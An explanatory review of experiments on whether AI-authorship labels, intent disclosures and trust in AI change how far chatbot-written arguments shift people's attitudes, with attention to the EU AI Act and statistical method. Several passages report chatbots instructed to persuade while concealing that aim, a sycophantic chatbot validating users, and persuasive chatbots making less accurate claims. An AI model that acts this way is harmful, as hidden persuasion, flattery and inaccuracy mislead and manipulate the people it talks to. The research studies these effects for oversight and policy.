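# Do trust in AI and AI-authorship labels change how persuasive AI is?

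## What the experiments measure: labels, trust and persuasion

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's opinions. Reading one short argument written by a model, or talking with one for a few minutes, often shifts people's agreement by several points on a 0–100 scale. Since 2023, researchers have been running experiments to test whether AI is less persuasive when people know they are dealing with AI, and whether it is more persuasive to people who trust AI more or know it better.

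The answer matters to lawmakers. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must also disclose the use of AI. Such text is exempt if it has gone through human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The one grace period, for adding machine-readable marks to the output of older generative systems, ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so all of Article 50 now applies.

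The Commission reasons that people who know they are talking to an AI can "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". That knowledge could make them more guarded or less. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) reports that people generally prefer human-written news, public health messages, donation appeals and social media posts. It adds that an AI label may also make people think of technical expertise, which could increase their trust. Psychologists had names for both reactions before today's chatbots existed. Algorithm aversion means giving advice or content less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for that reason.

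Researchers now hold roughly three views. Some think the label changes little because the content is what persuades people. Others think people do discount a source they know to be a machine, at least on some subjects. Still others think the effect depends entirely on what people believe about the AI's reliability and motives. Researchers in all three groups need to distinguish two kinds of notice. An AI-authorship label discloses that an AI wrote a message or is the conversation partner, but not the AI's purpose. An intent disclosure states that the AI has instructions to change the reader's opinion. Of the two, Article 50 requires only the label.

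### Fixed texts and live conversations

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, separates static experiments, in which people read a finished text, from interactive ones, in which they talk with a model.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a static experiment on 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes, from 0 to 100. Everyone with the same policy then read the same argument, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written and the researchers had checked for factual errors. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an "expert AI model" had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about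 the author. All participants then rated the policy again. Because the groups read the same arguments, a difference in how far their ratings moved can only come from the label or from chance.

The comparison group determines what an experiment on labels measures. Comparing the AI label with the human label isolates the reaction to the source. Comparing the AI label with no label comes closer to measuring the effect of a labelling law, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. In this experiment, 39% of readers who saw no label thought a person had written the text and 31% thought an AI had. An AI label would give readers who had already guessed AI little new information.

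In a debunking dialogue, researchers can't fix the text in advance because the chatbot responds to what the participant writes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used a design that others have since adapted. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they believe and the evidence that convinces them. The model summarizes this in one statement, and participants rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers exclude people who score below 50, since they hardly hold the belief. They randomly assign the rest to a chatbot instructed to argue them out of the belief by addressing the reasons they gave, or to a control chat on an unrelated topic. After three rounds, which take about eight minutes, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasion effect is how much more belief falls in the debunking group than in the control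 group.

*Science* has since issued an expression of concern about this paper, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data covering 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the paper. The errors concerned which participants and data rows the analysis included, not the conversation procedure, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%.

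Costello and colleagues told every participant that they were talking to an AI, so their experiment can measure persuasion and whether it is larger among people who trust AI, but not the effect of the label. Measuring that effect requires randomising what people are told about their partner. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) did this in a two-round version, introducing the chatbot to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) did it with a chatbot that argued for policies to 1,500 British adults. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and another saw the label with an intent disclosure.

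Experiments can't hold content constant as strictly in a conversation as in a fixed text. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot's server from receiving information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it directly. But people may write differently when they think their partner is a machine (Boissin and colleagues found that they used a slightly narrower vocabulary), and the chatbot responds to what they write. The measured effect of a label in a conversation therefore includes any effect of these changes in what the participant and the chatbot write.

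Some participants also miss the label or disbelieve it. Researchers usually ask participants afterwards who they thought wrote the text. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis, because dropping those who answer wrongly undoes part of the randomisation. People who doubt that a human expert wrote a text may be more suspicious in general than people who doubt that an AI did, so the groups that remain after both are dropped may no longer match. Boissin and colleagues attach this caveat to their own check.

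### Three quantities that look alike

"Does trust in AI matter?" can refer to at least two different numbers, and neither of them is the effect of a label.

Start with the label effect. Among people who all received the persuasive message, researchers can estimate

support after = b₀ + b₁ × label + b₂ × support before + error

where *label* is 1 for people who saw the AI label and 0 for the comparison group, and higher support means closer agreement with the message. The label effect is b₁, the average gap in points between labelled and unlabelled people who started from the same place. If the label makes people resist, b₁ is negative. Gallegos and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with a further control for the policy.

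Whether trust moderates the persuasion effect is a separate matter, and no label need come into it. A moderator is a characteristic with which the size of an effect varies. The comparison now runs between people who received the persuasive message and people who did not:

support after = c₀ + c₁ × message + c₂ × trust + c₃ × (message × trust) + c₄ × support before + error

The product in brackets is the interaction term. It equals a person's trust score if they received the message and zero if they did not, so c₃ is the message's additional effect for each additional point of trust. The coefficient c₂ accounts for differences between trusting and distrustful people that would have appeared without any message. Costello and colleagues estimated an interaction like c₃ in a larger regression that also included interactions for age, education, politics, trust in institutions and several other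 traits.

Trust might also moderate the label effect. People who distrust AI could mark a labelled message down while people who trust it take the label as a recommendation. Here everyone has received the message, and the label takes its place in the formula:

support after = d₀ + d₁ × label + d₂ × trust + d₃ × (label × trust) + d₄ × support before + error

Now d₃ is the change in the label effect for each additional point of trust. Gallegos and colleagues ran regressions of this form for five characteristics, including prior experience with AI tools. Prior experience measures familiarity with AI and should not be used as a measure of trust, since a person can use a chatbot every day and believe little of what it writes.

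A hypothetical example shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose half the people in a study trust AI and half distrust it, a coin toss decides who sees an AI label, and people in a control conversation do not change their views at all.

| Invented data | Shift without label | Shift with label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 14 points | 14 points | 0 |
| Distrustful users | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |
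| Gap between the groups | 6 points | 6 points | 0 |

If trust is 1 for the trusting users and 0 for the others, then c₁ is 8 and c₃ is 6, because the chatbot moves distrustful people by 8 points and trusting people by 8 + 6 = 14. But b₁ and d₃ are both zero, because the label has no effect on anyone. In these data, reminding distrustful people that they are talking to an AI would achieve nothing, so the 6-point gap does not imply that a reminder would put them on guard. Perhaps everybody already knows they are talking to a chatbot, so distrustful people are on guard before the label appears.

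A small change to the invented numbers can lead to the opposite mistake. If the label raises the trusting users' figure from 14 to 17 and lowers the distrustful users' figure from 8 to 5, the two changes cancel, so b₁ is still zero, while d₃ is 6. A researcher who looked only at the average would miss that the label affects both groups.

Researchers randomise messages and labels but not trust, so c₃ and d₃ describe whose views move further, not what would happen if a whole population came to trust AI more. People who trust AI may also be younger or readier to believe institutions of every sort, so the same regression should include such traits. Researchers should also ask about trust before the message, because an experiment can shift it. The treatments in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, for instance, lowered participants' general trust in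 AI chatbots by up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

The other caution is that failure to find moderation of the label effect is weak evidence that there is none, unless the study is very large. When a sample is split into equal halves, the standard error of the difference between their label effects is twice that of the overall label effect. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that about 1,500 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. For a sample of that size to have the same chance of detecting a difference in the label effect between two equal groups, that difference would have to be about 6 points.

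### Why ratings cannot stand in for attitudes

Many studies of labelled text collect credibility ratings, in which readers judge how believable or how good a message is, but never measure persuasion. Noels and colleagues treat perceived effectiveness as a proxy for persuasion, separate from direct outcomes such as attitude change. Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of the quality of political content do not reliably track how much it persuades people.

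The reason is that a rating is about the message, while an attitude is about the policy. One of the texts in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues argued that importing drugs jeopardises safety controls. A reader who learns that a machine wrote it may call it less trustworthy and still become more worried about safety controls. For the same readers, b₁ would be negative with the rating as the outcome, but could be zero with support for the policy as the outcome. A reader who already agreed with the text may also think it excellent without changing their attitude.

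Ratings might still matter outside the laboratory, where someone who thinks little of AI writing can stop reading. Experiments are mostly designed to prevent this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of chat before participants could go on, and they note that their study cannot capture people who would have seen a notice and never started talking to the chatbot.

### When "no significant difference" means little

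Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a labelled message moves people 1 point less than an unlabelled one, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −5 to +3. The difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a loss of 5 points, which would be half the message's effect if it moves people 10 points on average. The result therefore doesn't show that the label has no effect. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample may have been too small to detect a small difference.

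An equivalence test can support the stronger conclusion. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a bound, usually the smallest effect they would care about. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 3.7 points in either direction. They then ran two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop in persuasion of 3.7 points or more and one to rule out a rise of at least that size. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that any effect of the label is smaller than the bound. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −3.7 and +3.7. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in its own tail. Theirs ran from −1.97 to 2.08, so it passed. The invented study would fail because its 90% interval would run from about −4.4 to 2.4.

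A pass is more reassuring when the bound is tighter. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the chatbot moved participants who saw no label by 12.6 points, so a label effect of 3.7 points would have been nearly a third of that. Ruling out a one-point shift, which could matter in a campaign that reaches millions of voters, requires a tighter bound and a much larger sample.

Boissin and colleagues instead calculated a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well the data fit a model without label terms to how well they fit a model with them. A high ratio is evidence that labels have no effect, which a non-significant result alone is not. But the ratio depends on which label effects the fuller model treats as likely beforehand. If that model gives most of its weight to large effects, a small real effect can look like evidence of no effect.

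## The view that an AI label changes little

Researchers who expect AI labels to have little effect think that chatbots persuade people through the evidence they present. A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory has usually given a lot of relevant evidence and answered the person's reasons for believing it. That evidence is the same whether it is credited to an AI or a human. Boissin and colleagues therefore argue that a human expert who presented the same facts just as calmly should be equally persuasive, although they doubt that many humans could do so.

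Studies that count claims give this argument some support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned chatbots different instructions on how to persuade, counted the fact-checkable claims they made, and compared the counts with participants' attitudes afterwards. Arguments packed with information persuaded people most, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of claims also predicts which human persuaders do better. When the researchers limited how much the AI could say, it became no more persuasive than the humans. People then rated it lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, while their other ratings, such as enjoyment, held up.

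The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. For example, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that 62% of GPT-4o's claims in these experiments were accurate when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Still, evidence that content matters doesn't rule out an effect of the source. Readers who distrust AI might believe each claim a little less, and a message with twenty claims could still persuade them more than one with five. Only an experiment that varies the label can show whether the source also has an effect.

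### One policy argument, three labels

The policy arguments that Gallegos and colleagues tested raised readers' support by 9.74 points on average. The increase was 9.44 points with the "expert AI model" label, 10.73 with the "policy expert" label and 9.35 with neither label. The table shows the label effects in points, with 95% confidence intervals, adjusted for the policy and readers' initial support.

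| Comparison | All readers | Without those who doubted the label | Above the median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 (−2.89 to 0.80) | −1.82 (−3.74 to 0.10) | −3.13 (−5.80 to −0.46) |
| AI label against no label | 0.11 (−1.73 to 1.96) | −0.09 (−1.96 to 1.78) | −1.36 (−4.01 to 1.29) |

The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The standard error is 0.94 points, so this estimate would have passed an equivalence test with any bound above about 1.7 points, had the researchers planned one. The comparison with the human label is weaker evidence that the AI label changes little, because its interval includes a penalty of nearly 3 points. That is more than a quarter of how far readers moved when they thought a human expert wrote the text.

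Excluding the 86 readers who doubted the label widens the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.82 points (P = 0.063). It also weakens the randomisation, so this estimate deserves less weight than the first, but both are consistent with a real penalty of about 2 points.

Experience with AI tools made no detectable difference to the label effect. Compared with the human label, the AI label reduced the shift by 1.61 points among less experienced users and 0.40 points among more experienced ones. A sample this size could easily have missed a real difference of 3 or 4 points between the groups.

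Age is the one exception that Gallegos and colleagues report. The estimate for older readers has a P value of 0.044 after a correction for multiple comparisons, but that correction covers only the two age groups. Correcting across all twelve subgroups comparing the AI and human labels would give about 0.23. "Older" means above the median age, in a sample with a mean age of 40. Older readers also showed no significant penalty for the AI label compared with no label, so perhaps the human expert label attracted them more than the AI label put them off.

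The estimates by party, relative to the human label, are −2.85 points for Democrats and +2.52 for Republicans. Neither is significant after correction. If both effects were real, they would largely cancel out in an average.

One objection to this experiment is that its label called the AI an "expert". Transparency laws don't require such praise, and it may have offset some distrust of the AI.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a plainer label. They showed 3,861 British adults a news-style article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The participants came from a random sample of postal addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these experiments. For half of them, the article ended with a notice saying it was generated by ChatGPT,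 "an artificial intelligence". The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. Support for the policy fell by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale (P = 0.62). On a 0–100 scale, that is a change of about −0.5 points, with an interval from roughly −2.7 to 1.6.

So a plain label can lower a credibility rating and leave attitudes about the same. But Wang and colleagues asked about support only once, after the article, and had no group that read nothing, so their design can't show whether the article persuaded anyone. Half the participants read a balanced version that was hardly meant to persuade. There may have been no persuasive effect for the label to weaken.

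The texts that Gallegos and colleagues used may also have favoured a null result. They instructed GPT-4o to write 100 words with data from two expert sources and a quotation from an expert. The argument for paying college athletes, for example, cites $18.9 billion in college sports revenue and an estimate that an average college football player is worth $178,000 a year. Readers may find figures like these persuasive whoever presents them, but they might care more about who wrote a personal story. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for human-sounding appeals but didn't test any. Another experiment on labels, by Ballot and colleagues, did find a penalty.

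### The same chatbot as an AI and as an "expert"

Boissin and colleagues tested the label for a different reason. They thought it might be making the chatbot more persuasive. A machine has no political party or home town, and admitting doubt to it may be less embarrassing than admitting it to a person. If that is why debunking dialogues work, the chatbot should be less persuasive when people think it is human.

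Of the 955 participants, 506 had described a conspiracy theory they believed and 449 had described some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers varied both how they introduced the chatbot and whether it wrote in a human-like style. Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the introduction nor the style made a significant difference (all P > 0.25).

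The Bayes factor was about 518,000 in favour of the model without label terms. The fuller model had six extra terms, covering the introduction, the writing style and their interactions, and the ratio counts against all six together. Spread evenly, it comes to about 9 to 1 for each term, which is decent evidence that the introduction mattered little, but much weaker than the overall ratio. The article's main text gives no confidence interval for the label effect, so it is hard to say how large a penalty the data exclude.

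The study has two other weaknesses. The first is that the "expert" group wasn't explicitly told that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the group clearly wrote as if they had talked to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If a fifth or more of the group realized they were talking to an AI, any real difference between the groups would look smaller than it is. Adjusting for these suspicions didn't change the result.

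More people also dropped out of the "expert" condition than the AI condition, 47.5% against 42.7%. If the extra dropouts were the hardest to persuade, losing them would make the "expert" look more persuasive than it was, which could hide an advantage for the AI label. Boissin and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found no significant difference.

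### Adding the chatbot's purpose to the label

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice much closer to the European rule in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra talked with each participant for two to six rounds, arguing for one of 60 policies. The researchers picked policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, so that there would be an effect for a notice to reduce. They presented the conversation to every participant as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

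In the group with no notice, support rose by 12.6 points. A second group had to view a card for at least ten seconds, with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a notice that they were about to talk to a chatbot. A banner showed the same message throughout the chat. Support in this group rose by 13.1 points.

The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure gave the chatbot's aim, the position it would argue for, its order not to reveal that aim, and the text of its instructions. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points.

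Adjusting for initial attitudes shrinks the half-point gap between the first two groups to 0.06 points, well inside the equivalence bounds of ±3.7. The two groups would still have counted as equivalent with bounds as narrow as ±2.1 points, about a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The label also made no significant difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Inattention can't explain these results, because 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it.

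The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26), and the estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. The researchers counted phrases such as "I disagree" and found that 15.5% of people who saw the disclosure openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the label. The disclosure didn't make people significantly angrier, and those who saw it kept chatting slightly longer than people who saw no notice. But they thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties against it. Only 79% of them recalled the disclosure, so its effect on people who took it in was probably larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that effect at about 8.6 points.

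This third group makes the null result for the label more convincing, because it shows that the experiment could detect a notice's effect. But it also counts against the argument that persuasion depends only on content. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, yet its effect halved when people learned what those instructions were. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure mattered most: the aim, the method or the order to conceal it.

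### What people know before they see a label

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it was redundant. When asked afterwards whom they had talked to, 98% of participants who had seen no notice said an AI chatbot, as did 99% of those in the other two groups. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no notice falsely remembered an AI label.

If the label was redundant, the experiment can't show whether people care that they are talking to a machine. They may not care, or they may all have discounted the chatbot's arguments before any label appeared. If that happened, the 12.6-point shift might have been larger, say 15 points, had people believed they were talking to a human.

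The same ambiguity affects a larger experiment on personal advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on their ratings of the chatbot, how far they thought they were in the right or their willingness to make amends. The interval for willingness to make amends ran from −0.08 to 0.14 standard deviations, so any benefit was small. Presumably most of these people also knew they were talking to an AI without the banner.

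People scrolling through a feed may not know that AI wrote a post. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, asked people who had read unlabelled AI-written messages who had most likely written them, and 94.4% chose an option other than an AI program. The wording of the question may have raised that figure, since AI was only one of seven options and most of the others were human. When Gallegos and colleagues asked directly whether a human or an AI had written their unlabelled texts, far more readers suspected AI. Even so, many readers of AI-written posts would learn from a label that AI wrote them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't show whether labels are useful in feeds.

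Redundancy can't explain everything, though. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 95% of readers who saw the AI label believed that an AI had written the text, and 89% of those who saw the human label believed that a person had. The two groups read the same words with nearly opposite beliefs about who wrote them, yet their attitudes ended up only about a point apart. This is the strongest evidence that authorship itself matters little, but the comparison can't rule out a penalty of nearly 3 points. The much smaller estimate from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr comes from a setting where the label gave people almost nothing to react to.

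### American and Chinese chatbots

A study can avoid a redundant label by telling people something about an AI that they couldn't have guessed. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced a chatbot to 403 American adults as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Each participant debated the chatbot for three rounds on one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot argued against the participant's side.

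Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 0–100 scale, with no significant difference between the supposedly American and Chinese models. The Bayes factor was 12 in favour of no difference. The result also passed an equivalence test, but with a loose bound of 0.28 standard deviations, or about 5 points, which is nearly half the chatbot's effect.

People did notice the label. Before the conversation, they rated the model labeled Chinese about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on "human-like trust" (its benevolence and integrity), but just as competent. During the debate, they treated the two models much alike. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and explicit concessions roughly tripled after the first round under both labels. The evidence on counterarguments was inconclusive.

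People trusted the source less in one respect, but its arguments persuaded them about as much, as someone who thinks persuasion depends on content would expect. But every participant knew that the chatbot was an AI, so the experiment tested a different fact about the source rather than an AI-authorship label. Liu and colleagues also excluded 40 people who failed questions about what they had read, including the model's name and country. If anything, this should have made an effect of the model's label easier to find, because the remaining participants had paid attention to it.

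The choice of topics probably matters more. Neither of the topics Liu and colleagues used gave a Chinese company an obvious stake in the answer. They think the label might have more effect in a debate about trade or Taiwan, where China would gain from winning the argument. Warnings of political bias do make chatbots less persuasive, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Americans see China as a more distant opponent than the opposing political party.

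## The view that people discount what they know an AI wrote

The expectation that people will discount an AI's arguments predates chatbots and comes largely from research on forecasting. Simple statistical models usually forecast more accurately than human judges, but people often prefer the human's forecast.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied why people are reluctant to rely on algorithms. In their main task, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own next ten predictions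 or the model's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. When people saw the model make mistakes, they lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

This is narrower than a general dislike of algorithms. Participants who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. The advice came either from "an algorithm" or from earlier participants, but the number was the same. Logg and colleagues measured how much people used it:

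weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it came from the algorithm and 0.30 when it came from earlier participants. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with the participants'. People also gave algorithms more weight when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. But the preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

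Neither result applies directly to persuasion, because an argument gives people reasons to evaluate, whereas a bare number leaves them little to judge except its source.

### When people prefer the human

People's reactions to AI seem to depend on the kind of AI and what it is used for. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from experiments on 76,142 people and found an average penalty for AI of 0.21 standard deviations. People reacted worst to robots, and worse in transport and public safety than in business. The penalty was smaller in more realistic experiments and has shrunk over time, to almost nothing in the most recent years. However, these experiments cover many kinds of consumer response, not only persuasion.

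Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, looked at persuasion more directly. Across 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, AI was about as persuasive as humans overall. Its effect on attitudes did not differ significantly from that of humans, but it was worse at changing what people intended to do. According to a summary by CityU, Huang's university, AI was also less persuasive than humans as a decision-maker or doctor. The paper came out in August 2023, so few of its experiments can have used anything like ChatGPT.

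Some researchers expected an AI label to make messages more persuasive, because people often assume that machines are accurate and unbiased. This mental shortcut is known as the machine heuristic. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which partisan Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they thought an AI was the source. But people also assume that machines lack empathy and judgement, and *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues) counts those beliefs as part of the same heuristic. Defined that broadly, the heuristic can explain why a label makes a message more persuasive or less. Researchers can use it to predict a label's effect only if they specify which assumption people will make about a given topic.

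### Lower ratings for labelled messages

Early experiments on labelled text from language models mostly asked readers to rate the text. Karinshak and colleagues used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to write messages promoting vaccination. When no messages were labelled, readers rated these as more effective than messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Messages with an AI label scored lower on effectiveness and argument strength than messages with a CDC label or no label (recounted in Lim and Schmälzle, 2023, *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*).

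In Lim and Schmälzle's first study, 142 young adults rated whether each of 30 short messages put them off vaping. A language model had written half of the messages, and the rest were tweets by people. Accurate labels lowered the average rating of the AI messages from 4.31 to 4.23 on a five-point scale and raised that of the tweets from 4.18 to 4.21. The labels significantly narrowed the gap, but neither change was significant by itself. These ratings are closer to a measure of persuasion than credibility ratings are, but they still rely on people's own account of what influenced them.

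Noels and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which an AI label reduced the impact of political arguments. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, cite the experiment among studies of how reliable and persuasive readers perceive a text to be, so it too seems to be evidence about ratings. For news, Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, pooled 30 experiments and found that machine authorship slightly lowered credibility. It had no overall effect on how readers evaluated the articles, though it lowered evaluations of social and political news.

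A label might also change how carefully people read. Long and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real CDC posts on uncontroversial health topics. A notice that AI had generated or edited the posts lowered their credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and readers who saw it did slightly worse on questions about the content. The regression estimates a 17% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Long and colleagues describe this as knowing 17% less, but participants got 79% of the questions right on average, so the drop is only about 3 percentage points. A similar badge denying any use of AI had no such effect, so the badge itself probably didn't distract readers. If people skim a labelled argument, they may miss facts that would have persuaded them. The experiment didn't measure attitudes, so it can't show whether that happens.

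Lin and Zhang's experiment is harder to explain as a simple discount. In 2024, they asked 433 people in China to rate eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four posts were true and four were false. A random selection of the posts carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that it made the false claims seem more objective, but made readers feel the lack of a human expert's explanation in the true posts.

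The notice may also simply have made people less sure of their first impressions. Lin and Zhang had picked true posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale. On either explanation, people weren't just marking down whatever an AI had written. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI did penalise labelled true posts more, but they reported those attitudes after rating the posts, so the task may have influenced the attitudes they reported.

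### A bonus for experts or a penalty for AI

People may rate a message lower and still be persuaded by it, so experiments that measure beliefs matter more. In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that voter fraud was widespread in the 2020 presidential election. Participants in the treatment groups talked with GPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told each of these participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

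People in all three groups became less certain of their belief, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. The supposed expert reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow respondent did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not. ChatGPT wasn't detectably more persuasive to people who saw AI as objective and knowledgeable, which is some evidence against the machine heuristic.

Accounts of this result differ in emphasis. According to the paper's abstract, human experts have a "much stronger appeal". Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, writes that the AI label didn't seem to help or hinder persuasion, and that the content may matter more than the source. Neither account gives the size of the expert's advantage. Both rely on comparisons with the fellow respondent, which can't establish that the expert was more persuasive than ChatGPT. Suppose the expert reduced certainty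 by 4 points more than the fellow respondent, ChatGPT reduced it by 2 points more, and each comparison between two groups had a standard error of 1.5 points. The expert's 4-point advantage over the fellow respondent would be significant. Neither ChatGPT's 2-point advantage over the fellow respondent nor the 2-point gap between the expert and ChatGPT would be significant.

Even a clear gap between an expert label and an AI label could reflect a bonus for expertise and no penalty for AI. Adding a group that sees no named source helps separate the two. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, which showed 543 people in China a correction of the claim that pregnant women shouldn't get a flu vaccine. Belief in the corrected statement was 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale when the correction came from China's National Health Commission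 than when it came from the chatbot DeepSeek. But belief was only 0.10 points lower with DeepSeek than with an unspecified source, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.71). Because the study didn't measure belief beforehand, it can compare the sources but can't show how much any of them changed people's minds.

In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, messages labeled as written by a human expert were slightly more persuasive on average than messages labeled as written by AI, which were about as persuasive as unlabeled ones. In both this experiment and the previous one, naming a good human source seems to have increased persuasion more than naming AI reduced it.

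### Vaccine sceptics and a supposed human

Ballot and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a penalty for AI, although they had predicted the opposite. They thought people would worry less about losing face in front of a machine, feel less pressure from it and assume it was neutral.

Researchers recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and asked them to describe a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then argued against it for three rounds. The researchers told one group that they were talking to an AI, and another that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They supported this story with a detailed background, artificial delays, occasional spelling mistakes and sessions that ran only during office hours. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department.

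In the final sample of 554, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.06 points on a 0–100 scale under the AI label and rose by 0.82 points in the control group. Under the human label it fell by about 13 points, 5.88 more than under the AI label (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17). The drop was about the same for all three human identities. By the end, 18% of the human-label group and 12% of the AI-label group had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, but that difference wasn't significant (P = 0.13).

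Expertise can't easily explain this gap, because none of the supposed humans was a medical expert. For the same reason, the result is hard to reconcile with *Artificial Influence?*, where ChatGPT was about as persuasive under its own name as when it was presented as an ordinary person.

The biggest problem is that Ballot and colleagues excluded about a third of the human-label group, 87 people, because they doubted that they had talked to a human. Nobody in the AI-label group faced the same test, so its most suspicious members stayed in. If suspicious people are harder to persuade, the exclusions made the human label look more persuasive than it was. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible participants. The excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and initial confidence, and the result held after adjusting for a difference in gender, but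 none of these characteristics measures suspicion.

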